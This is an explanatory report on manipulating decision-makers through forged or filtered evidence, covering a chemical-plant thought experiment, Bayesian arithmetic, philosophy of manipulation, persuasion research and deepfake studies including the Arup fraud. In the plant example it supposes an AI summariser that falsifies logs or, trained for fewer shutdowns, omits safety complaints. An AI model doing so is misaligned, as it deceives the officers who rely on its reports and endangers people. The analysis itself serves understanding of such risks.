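# Influencing a decision-maker through fabricated or filtered evidence

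## What it means to influence someone through evidence

People who make important decisions rarely see the facts for themselves. A judge reads documents and hears witnesses, a minister reads briefings, and each acts on these materials. Whoever controls the materials can therefore change the decision without speaking to the person who makes it. Forged letters, suppressed reports and doctored accounts are old ways of doing this. Computers have added synthetic images and recordings, and many organisations now let AI systems file, sort and summarise the information their staff rely on.

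In this report, the *target* is the person or body whose decision someone is trying to influence. The *fabricator* is whoever forges, filters or falsifies evidence the target sees, and may be a human, an organisation or an AI system. A *channel* is a route by which information reaches the target, such as a document, a witness, a sensor or a summary.

### Reasons, incentives and observations

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes between influencing a decision by changing a person's options and by changing how the person understands them. In its example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work longer hours. She can argue that shoppers stay out later in summer, so late shifts bring in more commission. If that fails, she can offer overtime pay, and if that fails too, she can threaten to fire them. The argument gives the team a reason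 to examine, while the pay and the threat change their incentives.

The manager could also change what the team observes. Suppose she offers the staff no argument or money, but alters the sales figures on the office screen so that evenings look busier than they are. The staff read the figures, conclude for themselves that evenings pay, and volunteer for the late shift.

Gorin's *Reasons and the Wrongness of Manipulation* quotes a harmless case of this kind from the philosopher Carol Rovane. A prankster wants a housemate to take an umbrella. He knows that she takes hers whenever the others have taken theirs, which she checks by looking at the stand near the door. He removes every umbrella but hers. She sees the stand, infers that the others expect rain, and takes her umbrella. The prankster has made no claim, so she has nothing to doubt or rebut. His plan also depends on her reasoning well,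 because a housemate who drew no conclusions from the stand would have left without her umbrella.

Changing what someone observes is different from changing the situation they must act in, although one trick can do both. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) retells Joel Rudinow's story of a man who wants a bed in a psychiatric ward. He stages a suicide attempt in front of a police officer, who believes it, takes him to the hospital and asks it to admit him. The psychiatrist sees through the act, but the hospital's rules require her to admit him. The officer acted on false evidence, while the psychiatrist acted only because of the rules.

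Philosophers often distinguish influence on a person's mind from influence on their surroundings, and Noggle points out that Iago's trick with the handkerchief in *Othello* fits this distinction badly. Iago only drops an object where it will arouse suspicion, but his purpose is to change what Othello believes. Tampering with evidence usually works the same way, in that the fabricator changes things in the world and the target draws a conclusion from them.

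### The chemical plant

Consider a safety officer at a chemical plant. The plant depends on a reactor vessel that works under pressure, and every month the officer decides whether to keep the plant running or shut it down for repairs. A needless shutdown costs several days of production. A weakened vessel could burst and release toxic gas. The officer cannot see inside the vessel, so she relies on three channels:

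- an inspection certificate, which an outside inspector issues if the vessel meets the required standard
- a summary of staff reports, in which operators note leaks, odd noises and alarms at the end of each shift
- a pressure log, which records the readings of sensors on the vessel and would reveal any rise above the safe limit.

All three pass through one AI system, which receives and files the certificate, summarizes the staff reports, and collects and charts the sensor readings. The officer opens a page showing the certificate, the summary and the chart. She does not discuss the decision with the system and would ignore any advice it offered.

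Now suppose the vessel is corroded. The inspector has refused a certificate, six of the month's forty staff reports mention a hissing valve, and the pressure has twice gone above the limit. A fabricator who wants the plant to keep running can deal with each channel differently.

He can forge the certificate by producing a document with the inspector's name, stamp and reference number for an approval the inspector never gave. He can filter the staff reports by leaving the six out of the summary and covering only the other thirty-four. Every sentence in that summary is true, and the officer could confirm any of them with the operator who wrote the report. He can falsify the pressure log by replacing the two peaks with ordinary values. The sensors worked, but the log no longer matches what they measured.

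Forging the certificate and altering the log are both *fabrication*, which means producing evidence that misrepresents where it came from or what it records. Leaving out the six reports is *filtering*, which means passing on some true items and withholding others so that the selection misleads. The fabricator might be the AI system itself, a plant manager with access to the system's files, or an intruder, and the page the officer sees would look the same in each case.

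### How far evidence should move a belief

Probability theory can describe what the fabricator gains. The *prior* is the probability a person gives to a claim before seeing a piece of evidence, and the *posterior* is the probability they give it afterwards. The *likelihood ratio* measures how far the evidence should move their belief. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 should leave the belief unchanged.

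The arithmetic is simplest with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 80% corresponds to odds of 4 to 1. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose the officer is initially 80% confident that the vessel is sound, which is odds of 4 to 1. She runs the plant only if the probability is above 95%, so without further evidence she would shut it down. She knows from experience that the inspector certifies 90 out of 100 sound vessels and 5 out of 100 unsound ones, so a certificate has a likelihood ratio of 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. A certificate therefore raises her odds to 4 × 18 = 72 to 1, a probability of about 98.6%, and she keeps the plant running.

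The inspector withholds a certificate from 10 out of 100 sound vessels and from 95 out of 100 unsound ones, so a refusal has a likelihood ratio of 0.10 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.105. If she had seen the inspector's real verdict, a refusal, her odds that the vessel was sound would have dropped to about 0.42 to 1, a probability of roughly 30%. The forgery raised that probability to nearly 99% instead.

Her multiplication was correct, but the figure of 18 describes how this inspector behaves, and the inspector did not issue the certificate. A forger who supplies a certificate whatever the vessel's condition makes it equally probable either way. Its true likelihood ratio was therefore 1, and her estimate should have stayed at 80%. To use a figure lower than 18, she would have had to allow for possible forgery before doing the calculation.

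The value of evidence from the other two channels likewise depends on how it was produced. A summary without complaints is good evidence that the vessel is sound if the system passes on every complaint, but no evidence if the system drops them. A smooth pressure chart supports the claim only to the extent that it would have looked different if the pressure had risen. In work on Bayesian persuasion, economists study what a sender can gain by designing what a rational receiver learns.

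### Persuasion, deception and manipulation

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion and coercion. Susser and colleagues define rational persuasion as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can reflect on and evaluate. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one. They also count a manager's offer of overtime pay as persuasion, since she makes it openly and leaves the choice to her staff. Their category of persuasion therefore covers both reasons and some incentives, and they distinguish it from manipulation by its openness.

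To deceive someone is to cause them to believe something false, whereas to lie is to assert a falsehood, whether or not anyone believes it. A forged certificate deceives nobody if nobody reads it, and a person can deceive without saying anything false. In one of Gorin's examples, a man wants to keep his friend, a Catholic who prefers to date Catholics, away from a Catholic woman. He mentions that he saw her going into a synagogue. She was there to discuss a charity event, but the friend concludes that she is Jewish. The filtered summary at the plant also deceives with true statements, arranged so that a reasonable reader will conclude something false.

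Manipulation is harder to define. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups most accounts into three families: influence that bypasses reason, trickery, and pressure short of coercion. Philosophers who favour the trickery account treat deception as one kind of manipulation, the kind that induces a faulty belief. Other kinds may induce misplaced guilt or unwarranted fear. All three methods at the plant are trickery in this sense, and none of them puts pressure on the officer.

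Susser and colleagues offer a rival definition of manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. This includes influence that goes unnoticed because it undermines assumptions that are usually reliable. The officer assumes that a document with the inspector's stamp came from the inspector, and the forger relies on that assumption. Noggle objects that nagging, guilt trips and peer pressure are manipulative even though everyone can see them. This counts against the general definition, but it hardly applies to influence through evidence, because a forgery fails if the target recognises it as one.

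An AI system raises a further difficulty because Susser and colleagues also require that someone intends the influence to be hidden. Suppose that the company trains its summarising system to produce summaries that lead to fewer shutdowns. The system might come to omit complaints even though nobody at the company wanted it to. Noggle sets out several possible responses. We could drop the requirement of intention, say that machines manipulate only in a looser sense, or follow Michael Klenk in treating manipulation as a kind of carelessness about whether one's influence reveals good reasons to the target. The choice affects whom we should blame, but the officer's beliefs are wrong in any case.

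Definitions also affect what researchers measure. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) includes misrepresenting information in its definition of manipulation, and treats deception as a special case. In its experiments, which had 10,101 participants in the United Kingdom, the United States and India, people chatted with a language model for at least five turns, and the researchers recorded how their beliefs and choices changed. A control group instead read static information cards that the researchers had selected to favour one option. The comparison therefore measures what a conversation adds to one-sided written material, but not the effect of the selection, which corresponds to the filtered summary.

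### Sound reasoning from false inputs

According to *An Elusive Concept* (Cohen, 2025), the most popular definition of manipulation is influence that either bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities. Influence bypasses these capacities when it doesn't engage them, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as people imagine, and subverts them when it engages them but makes them work badly. Forged evidence fits this definition poorly. The officer read the certificate, recalled the inspector's record, updated her belief by the correct amount and applied a sensible rule, so it is not obvious what the forger bypassed or subverted.

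Gorin (2014), in *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, argues that the definition is false. One of his examples is a candidate who privately doubts all religion but quotes scripture to devout voters. They infer that he is like them and vote for him. He has manipulated them, but his strategy works only if they can draw that inference. Gorin accepts that manipulators often do interfere with reasoning, as when officials frighten the public before proposing a security law, or exploit an existing weakness, as when a doctor says that 10% of patients die rather than that 90% survive. The forger at the plant does neither, since the officer is calm and would have reached the same conclusion whatever the certificate's wording.

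Gorin himself sets out a good reply for defenders of the definition. They can say that reasoning is meant to guide people towards what the real reasons support, whether or not people know of those reasons. Corrosion in the vessel wall is a real reason to shut the plant down. The forger gave the officer a false belief that kept her reasoning from serving this purpose, and it is fair to call that subversion even if every step she took was valid.

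Gorin answers with a case in which the target is never led away from good reasons. Someone plans to tell an enormous lie in two months, and prepares by giving sound advice and making true claims that are easy to verify. He then has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. His victim had good grounds for every belief and acted well on each, but would rightly feel manipulated on discovering the plan. Suppose, in the plant example, that the vessel is sound and the forger made the certificate because no inspection had taken place. The officer still decides to keep the plant running because of a forgery, even though the facts support her decision.

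Massimo Renzo's account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports it, covers both versions. Renzo agrees that manipulators use their targets' reason instead of bypassing it, but he thinks they interfere with the targets' efforts to respond to the reasons they have. The targets then do either the wrong thing or the right thing for the wrong reason. Noggle's worry about accounts of this type is that "reason" has several senses. The evidence in front of the officer gave her every reason to run the corroded plant, although the actual state of the vessel gave her every reason to stop it. Much of the dispute seems to depend on which of these standards a philosopher applies. Susser and colleagues avoid it by making awareness the test, and they say explicitly that a person can be manipulated and still decide rationally.

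Neither side claims that the officer reasoned badly from what she was given. Training in logic or a habit of resisting rhetoric would not have changed her decision, because the error was already in the certificate she read.

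## Why resisting arguments does not protect against false evidence

A flawed argument can persuade someone who is unable to find the flaw. Some people who know this decide in advance not to act on certain kinds of argument, however convincing they sound. This defence works well against clever talkers but much less well against fabricators, because a person who ignores arguments must still rely on something, usually documents, records and her own observations.

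### Refusing to act on arguments

Slate Star Codex's *[REPOST] Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a reprint of a 2013 essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, is a well-known account of this defence. When he was young, Alexander read pseudohistory, including Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, and found it obviously correct. The rebuttals then seemed so devastating that he could not understand how he had ever believed the book. The replies to the rebuttals convinced him again, and he changed sides several more times.

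He escaped by reading other writers of the same kind. Several of them offered what looked like insurmountable evidence, but their theories contradicted one another. Noah's Flood could not be a memory of both the fall of Atlantis and a change in the Earth's orbit. At least some of the arguments that had convinced him were therefore false, and he concluded that he was gullible about ancient history. He now accepts what professors of archaeology believe. If someone gives him a brilliant argument that they are wrong about the Bronze Age, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

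Alexander gives a Bayesian reason for this. If false arguments in a field sound as convincing as true ones, then an argument's convincingness has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change a belief. He applies this rule mainly to notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. He thinks people with less practice in argument should apply it more widely, since otherwise any politician or dishonest businessman could talk them into anything. He also admits that only people who never learn the rule can discover that something basic and unquestioned is wrong.

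The safety officer at the chemical plant already follows a version of the rule, since she would ignore any advice from the AI system. Suppose the plant manager has forged the inspection certificate and now sends her twenty pages arguing that corrosion in this type of vessel is harmless. She can find no mistake in the pages, but she knows that he wants to avoid a shutdown and is better at this sort of argument than she is, so she puts them aside and looks at the forged certificate.

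Her rule worked on the twenty pages because she could see that someone was trying to convince her. She had no such warning with the certificate, which seemed to be a record of a past event, made by someone with no interest in her decision.

The rule also pushes people towards particular sources. Alexander relies on the professors, and he praises doctors who ignore exciting new findings until these have gone through repeated studies and meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. This is sensible when the danger comes from plausible theories, but if a fabricator planted false results in enough of the underlying studies, those results would reach the doctors through the institutions they trust most.

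### Evidence that seems to have no author

The philosopher Paul Grice described the difference between these routes in *Meaning* (1957), while working out what it is for a person to mean something. In his example, someone could make Mr X suspect that his wife is too friendly with Mr Y by showing him a photograph of the pair or by drawing a picture of the same scene. The drawing affects Mr X only if he thinks the artist means to inform him and is not just doodling. The photograph would make him suspicious even if he had found it in his room by accident.

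Mr X can therefore protect himself against the drawing by distrusting the artist. Distrusting whoever handed him the photograph helps him far less, because the scene in front of the camera is what persuades him. In Grice's other example, which is closer to fabrication, someone leaves B's handkerchief near a murder scene so that a detective will conclude that B did it. The plan can work without the detective recognising anyone's intention, and would probably fail if he recognised it.

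A target could learn to ask who placed the handkerchief or made the photograph, and so treat evidence with some of the suspicion she reserves for arguments. Probability theory can show how much this protects her and what its drawbacks are.

### Allowing for a possible fabricator

Suppose a document is 80% likely to appear if a claim is true and 1% likely to appear if it is false. Its likelihood ratio is 80. A target who initially gave the claim a probability of 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, should move to odds of 80 to 9 after seeing the document, or a probability of about 90%.

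Now suppose she allows a 10% chance that a fabricator controls the channel and would supply the document whether or not the claim is true. In the other 90% of cases the document behaves as before. The two probabilities become:

if the claim is true: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82

if the claim is false: 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The likelihood ratio is now 0.82 ÷ 0.109, or about 7.5, so her belief rises from 10% to only 46%. Most of the change comes from the second line, because a possible forger makes the document about eleven times as common when the claim is false but hardly affects how often it appears when the claim is true.

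The result depends heavily on the size of the allowance, as the same calculation with other values makes clear:

| Allowance for a fabricator | Likelihood ratio | Belief after seeing the document |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 90% |
| 1% | 40 | 82% |
| 5% | 14 | 60% |
| 10% | 7.5 | 46% |
| 30% | 2.8 | 24% |
| 50% | 1.8 | 17% |
| 90% | 1.1 | 11% |

Allowing for forgery also limits how far evidence from the channel can change a belief. Suppose a document always appears when a claim is true and, unless someone forges it, never appears when the claim is false. If the allowance is a 10% chance of forgery when the claim is false, the document's likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10, so it could raise a 10% belief to about 53% at most. Better inspectors or more careful tests would not raise that limit, because their findings could still be forged before reaching the decision-maker.

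Alexander's rule about arguments fits the same formula. In pseudohistory, he assumes that a convincing case would turn up whether or not the theory was true, which amounts to an allowance of 100%. Someone who resists arguments but trusts documents has set the allowance close to 100% for arguments but close to zero for documents, so a fabricator can still mislead them with a forged document.

Choosing a better figure is difficult. The officer can estimate how often the inspector makes honest mistakes, because some come to light when a vessel fails or a later inspection gives a different result, but she cannot count successful forgeries. Because a forger chooses when to act, she can also learn little from three years of genuine certificates about whether the manager would forge one in a month when a shutdown would ruin him. If she is unsure whether the right allowance is 1% or 10%, her belief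 according to the table should be 82% or 46% respectively, and she cannot tell from the document which is right.

The formula assumes that the fabricator would supply the document whether or not the truth favors him. If he forges only when it doesn't, the ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.109, or about 7.3, so this assumption matters much less than the probability that a fabricator is present.

The officer began at 80% and needs more than 95% to run the plant. If she allows for a 10% chance of forgery, the certificate's ratio falls from 18 to about 6.3, which still takes her to about 96%, so she will run the plant even if the certificate is forged. With a 20% allowance, the ratio is about 3.8 and she reaches only 94%, so she shuts the plant down even if the certificate is genuine.

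If her allowance is below about 15%, a forged certificate succeeds every time. Above that, no certificate can persuade her by itself, so there is a needless shutdown every month the vessel is sound. In either case, she still cannot tell a genuine certificate from a forged one. To do that, she would need evidence from other sources, which adds little if the same party controls those too.

A very high allowance has a further danger: if the target applies it to everything, her belief stays close to where it started. An officer who began at 97% and thought that any report might be fake would keep the plant running through every warning. A fabricator who cannot make a target believe his evidence may be nearly as content if she stops believing anyone else's, and some people exploit this by casting doubt on genuine recordings.

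### How people check what others tell them

The calculation describes what a careful target ought to do. Psychologists have also studied when people become suspicious. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) propose that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against misinformation from other people. In their account, the communicative acts that prompt us to try to understand a speaker also trigger this vigilance. We consider whether the speaker is competent and well-meaning, and whether the message fits what we already believe.

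They contrast this with perception. If you believe that Joan is in the garden and then hear her talking in the living room, you change your belief automatically. If someone tells you something that conflicts with your beliefs, you can dismiss the speaker as unreliable, accept the correction, or work out whether to give up the belief or your trust in the speaker. Even small children seem to give priority to what they perceive. In experiments modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity studies, most three-year-olds trusted their own eyes over the consistently false judgments of the experimenters' accomplices.

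A fabricator benefits whenever people treat his evidence as they treat what they perceive. The officer comes close to doing this with the plant's pressure log. She reads the curve much as she would read a gauge on the vessel, without asking what someone might want her to believe. The certificate is more complicated because it is a statement, and Sperber and colleagues would expect her to be vigilant about it. But she directs her vigilance at the inspector, whom she knows to be competent and honest, and he did not write the certificate. She also finds its content plausible, since she already thought that the vessel was probably sound.

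Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson had argued that showing and telling are ends of a continuum. Evidence can fall anywhere on it, so a habit of resisting persuasion probably weakens gradually as evidence looks less like somebody's statement.

Research on advertising supports the same conclusion. In 1994 the marketing scholars Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed the persuasion knowledge model. They argued that people learn over a lifetime how advertisers and salespeople try to influence them, and use this knowledge to interpret and cope with later attempts. A customer who recognises a compliment as a sales tactic, for example, interprets it differently. This knowledge can help only when the target recognises an attempt at persuasion, and forgers design their documents to prevent that.

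*Epistemic Vigilance* mainly proposes a programme of research and does not claim to prove each part of it. Researchers disagree about how vigilant people are by default. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues gave participants invented facts about Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. When distracted during the signal, participants tended to remember false statements as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept what they hear and reject it only afterwards. But learning that a Monishna is not a star had no further implications for participants, so they had little reason to make the effort to reject the statement. Uri Hasson and colleagues later used statements whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no automatic acceptance.

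People may therefore be fairly careful with statements that matter to them, but this does not make them good at detecting lies. Research that Sperber and colleagues review found that people are poor at spotting liars from their behaviour, even after training and even when the liars are three years old. People who read a forged document do not have even this behaviour to judge by.

### Experiments with false evidence

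Some of the clearest experiments test false evidence against a person's own memory. In *The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (1996), Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel had participants work on a reaction-time task at a computer, at either a fast or a slow pace. The experimenter then accused them of damaging the machine by pressing the wrong key. All were innocent and at first denied it. An accomplice of the researchers then said either that she had seen the participant press the key or that she had not.

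Participants who worked fast and faced a false witness were more likely to sign a confession than those who worked slowly and faced no false witness. The first group was also more likely to believe they were guilty and to make up details that fitted the belief, which a wish to end the argument would not explain. These people had rejected the accusation when it came from the accuser, but some accepted it after hearing from a bystander who seemed to have no stake in the matter.

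The witness's statement was still something participants were told. *Innocent but proven guilty* (Nash and Wade, 2009) came closer to separating the effect of seeing evidence from the effect of being told about it. Participants completed a computer gambling task and returned later the same day, when the researchers falsely accused them of cheating. The researchers told everyone that a video proved it, and showed half of them a doctored recording. Those who saw the recording were more likely to confess without resistance and to come to believe that they had cheated. Both groups had heard the same claim about the video, so the difference reflects the effect of seeing it.

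Psychologists have since run more such experiments, and Woody, Stewart and Pulos (2018) pooled them in a meta-analysis, *The prevalence of false confessions in experimental laboratory simulations*. Kassin and his co-authors (2025) explain in a review of police-induced confessions that databases of wrongful convictions also include innocent people who confessed to real crimes. Real suspects face pressures that a student at a keyboard does not, so researchers cannot use their confessions to isolate the effect of false evidence.

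Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Human Memories*, tested AI-edited pictures on 200 people in the United States. Everyone looked at 24 ordinary images for two minutes and then played Pac-Man for two minutes. Four groups of 50 then saw different second sets. One group saw the original images again, and another saw a set in which AI had altered half the images. A third saw short AI-generated videos made from the original images, and the fourth saw videos made from the partly altered set. The edits were small, such as removing a bride's smile or adding a military vehicle to a scene. Finally, participants answered questions about the original images.

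The researchers counted false memories across the 12 images that had altered versions:

| What participants saw second | False memories out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Original images | 2.3 |
| Videos made from the originals | 2.8 |
| AI-edited images | 3.8 |
| Videos made from AI-edited images | 4.6 |

The last group therefore made about twice as many errors as the first. It was also more confident in them, averaging 5.4 on a seven-point scale against 4.5. Participants made these errors even though they had seen the genuine pictures minutes earlier and the second set was labelled as AI-enhanced, though the label did not include what the software had changed.

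The study also provides indirect evidence on whether a sceptical temperament helps. The researchers asked participants how far they agreed with statements such as "The official media provides false information". Their scepticism, measured this way, had no significant relationship with false memories. Of the personal characteristics examined, only age did, and its effect was small. But distrusting official media differs from having a policy of ignoring arguments, and a modest benefit could easily go undetected in groups of 50. Participants also had little reason for caution, because they believed they were giving feedback on an image filter and nothing depended on their answers.

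These experiments show that false evidence can override a person's own recent experience, which ought to be one of the better protections against it. The participants were not selected for resisting arguments or asked to resist them. An officer who had glanced at the gauge during a pressure peak might come to doubt her recollection after studying a smooth chart, and refusing to listen to the manager would not help her memory.

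### When arguments carry alleged facts

This distinction between arguments and evidence may seem too sharp, because few people argue from logic alone. The manager's twenty pages would be full of claims about steel, pressure and accident rates, and anyone they persuaded would mostly have accepted his facts. If so, resisting arguments and resisting false evidence may be the same skill.

Recent work on AI persuasion gives this objection considerable support. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text chat with an AI system or a human persuader. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues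 and spent about eight paid hours preparing, but the AI systems still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did.

The AI systems' advantage seems to have come from the amount of information they supplied. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI systems produced 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI systems to human length and speed, the number of checkable factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Across 13 experimental conditions, the average number of such claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The same researchers had already reported in a 2025 *Science* article that conversations with more checkable claims are more persuasive.

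False claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants also seemed unable to tell the two apart, since the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

There is some doubt about this explanation, because limiting the AI systems to short, slow messages also made participants feel less understood and enjoy the conversation less. However, these ratings fell only about half as much as those for strength of argument and for how much people had learned. It is also unclear whether each claim adds to the persuasion, whether more claims give a better chance of finding one that appeals to the listener, or whether people take a long list as a sign of a strong case. But in all of these cases, the measured persuasion worked largely through alleged facts.

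It is harder to say what the results imply for people determined to resist. Among participants who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to humans. Prior disagreement is therefore weak protection, but it is different from resolving not to let a stranger change one's mind. Hackenburg and colleagues did not ask any group to resist, and they note that people who would not choose to have such conversations may respond differently. They also did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or a machine, so anyone with a rule of ignoring what AI systems say would not have known when to apply it.

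The effects also faded. The AI systems had shifted opinion by 12.9 points, but five to ten months later the shift had shrunk to 1.9. That matters for elections, but it would help little when someone must decide the same afternoon. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children straight after the conversation. Those who had talked to an AI system gave about 21 pence more on average than a control group. About four and a half months later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect on a new decision to donate, but the original money had already gone to the charity.

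The objection is therefore right that there is little difference between argument and evidence for an ordinary listener. For someone who follows Alexander's rule, a claim's apparent source matters more than that difference. All 37 claims in the conversation come from one visible source, so a person who distrusts that source can set them all aside without judging which are false. If one of those claims reaches her in a certificate, it appears under the inspector's name, and she no longer has that reason to set it aside.

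The two routes can also work together. Suppose the manager tells the officer that the vessel passed its inspection last week. She does not take his word for it and checks the file, where she finds the certificate he put there.

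## Forged documents and synthetic media

A forged certificate works only if the officer who receives it acts on it. The forger needs content that fits her expectations, a convincing form, a plausible route into her files, and a moment when she has some reason not to check. Strength in one of these can make up for weakness in another.

### What a forgery has to get right

A forger can use much weaker evidence when the target already half believes the claim. The officer starts at 80% and runs the plant above 95%, so a document with a likelihood ratio of 4.75 is enough to move her. If she had started at 10%, it would need a ratio of 171. A claim she already half believes will probably meet less scrutiny too. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) cites earlier research on *deepfakes*, AI-generated recordings that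 appear to show someone doing or saying something he did not, which found that people were less likely to spot a deepfake video when they agreed with its content.

The form has to pass only the checks the target actually makes. If the officer checks only the inspector's name, stamp and reference number, the forger must get those right but can ignore the creation date in the file's metadata.

People judge where something came from by how it reached them. The officer would distrust a certificate sent from an unknown phone number, however good it looked, but she would have no reason to ask who put one in the folder where certificates always appear.

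Most forgeries would fail if the target asked the supposed author, so the forger wants to discourage this. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 1% chance that an inspector's certificate is forged, and that acting on a forged one would cost £10 million. A check that would certainly expose a forgery is then worth up to £100,000 to her. Phoning the inspector costs far less. But if the inspector is away until Tuesday and the plant must stand idle until then, the check may cost more than it is worth. An instruction to keep the matter secret can also deter her from checking, because asking a colleague would mean disobeying it.

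### The Arup video call

In early 2024, fraudsters took HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) from the engineering and design firm Arup. The Hong Kong police and the company have confirmed the main facts.

An employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a "confidential transaction", apparently from the firm's chief financial officer in Britain. According to the police account in HKU's *Engineering giant Arup falls victim to deepfake scam* (2024), he suspected a phishing email, but dropped his doubts after joining a video call with people who looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. A police superintendent told reporters, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2024), that the scammers had impersonated everyone on the call except the victim. They had used video and audio of the real people from YouTube.

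Arup said in a statement reported by MyJoyOnline that the fraud had compromised none of its internal systems. An outsider can send a message and set up a conference call without access to those systems, and the employee seems to have judged both by who appeared to be behind them.

The fake chief financial officer asked for 15 transfers to five Hong Kong bank accounts, as Dezeen reported, and the employee discovered the fraud when he raised the matter with headquarters. Checking with headquarters before the first transfer would have exposed it. The demand for confidentiality probably discouraged him from doing so, and he must have seen little point in asking headquarters about an instruction that its finance chief seemed to have just given him face to face.

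His first suspicion was correct, but he abandoned it because of what looked like much better evidence. A video call with several familiar colleagues is very strong evidence against fraud if only those colleagues can appear on it. The police told the South China Morning Post that they had never before seen a fake video conference used in such a scheme in the city, so he had little reason to allow for one.

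The Arup case shows that such a fraud can succeed, but not how often. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that the use of AI-generated content in scams and fraud is well documented, but systematic data on its prevalence and severity are still limited.

### How well people recognise synthetic media

In most detection experiments, participants see a mixture of real and synthetic items and judge which are which. If half the items are fake, someone who guesses will be right 50% of the time.

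*Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel, Lalgi and colleagues, 2024) pooled the results of 56 papers. According to Ceartas' *Deepfake Detection Benchmark (Quarterly)*, a vendor's page that relays the study's figures, the 86,155 participants were 55% accurate overall. People did best with audio (62%), followed by video (57%) and still images (53%). The researchers titled the preprint *As good as chance*. They last searched for papers in October 2024, so these figures describe fakes made with older software, but there is no obvious reason to expect people to do better against newer fakes.

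A likelihood ratio shows how little a viewer should rely on her impression that a video is genuine. Suppose she correctly identifies 57% of real videos and 57% of fake ones. Her impression that a video is genuine then has a likelihood ratio of 0.57 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.3. If she was 90% sure the video was genuine before looking closely, that impression should make her about 92% sure.

Help with detection improves accuracy somewhat. In a newer meta-analysis limited to faces, *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy reached 62.2% in experiments that tried to improve detection, but they advise caution about what this means in practice. By the same arithmetic, that accuracy would raise the viewer's confidence from 90% to about 94%. Somoray, Miller and Holmes (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*,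 found mixed results from attempts to improve detection. They also report that performance depends on the viewer's analytical thinking, the quality of the fake, and familiarity with the person it depicts, although familiarity did not protect the Arup employee.

These experiments may overstate people's ability to spot fakes, because participants know to look for them. Hedrih (2024), in *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings*, describes a British experiment that did not tell participants this at first. People who watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people whose set included a deepfake. When the researchers then asked participants to pick out the fake from five videos, only 21.6% identified it correctly. This result is better than it sounds, because a correct answer also required recognizing the other four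 videos as genuine, so the score for guessing is not one in five. The paper Hedrih describes, *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, concludes that a warning label does not enable people to look closer and see the flaws for themselves, which means that viewers who heed a label are trusting whoever attached it.

### Influence that survives a warning

In three experiments, Clark and Lewandowsky tested whether a trustworthy label solves the problem. They made the videos themselves so that nobody could have seen them before.

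In the first two experiments, American participants watched a one-minute video in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seemed to admit in a bar that he had taken a bribe. The researchers made a real version with an actor, a deepfake with another man's face swapped in, and a control version in which the noise of a slot machine covered the incriminating words. Participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to +3 (definitely guilty), with "impossible to say" at zero.

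The first experiment compared 75 people who saw the deepfake after a warning that it was fake with 100 who saw the control version. The warned group gave an average rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 for the control group, and thought Carter less suitable for a public position. Of the 52 people in the warned group who said they believed the video was a deepfake, 28 still relied on it to conclude that he was guilty.

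The second experiment, with 275 people, added the real video and a generic warning, which told viewers only that deepfakes exist. This table gives the share of each group who judged Carter guilty because of what they saw in the video:

| Video | No warning | Generic warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepfake | 86.5% | 62.5% | 47.1% |
| Real | 89.7% | 82.1% | 65.8% |

The figure was 10.4% in the control group, so the specific warning removed about half of the deepfake's effect. The third experiment had a similar result. It showed 223 people in the United Kingdom a video of a vegan influencer who seemed to confess to eating meat, which the researchers had generated with software trained on a single three-minute clip of the actor. The share of viewers who believed the confession was 87.5% without a warning and 56% with one.

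Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge a possible flaw in the design. Carter was fictional, so participants had to imagine a world in which he was real but the video of him was fake. Someone who lost track of this might treat the confession as part of the story, as a film audience accepts that a character committed a crime shown on screen. None of the participants' written explanations suggested such confusion, but the researchers cannot rule it out. The groups were also small, with 34 to 75 people seeing a deepfake after a specific warning.

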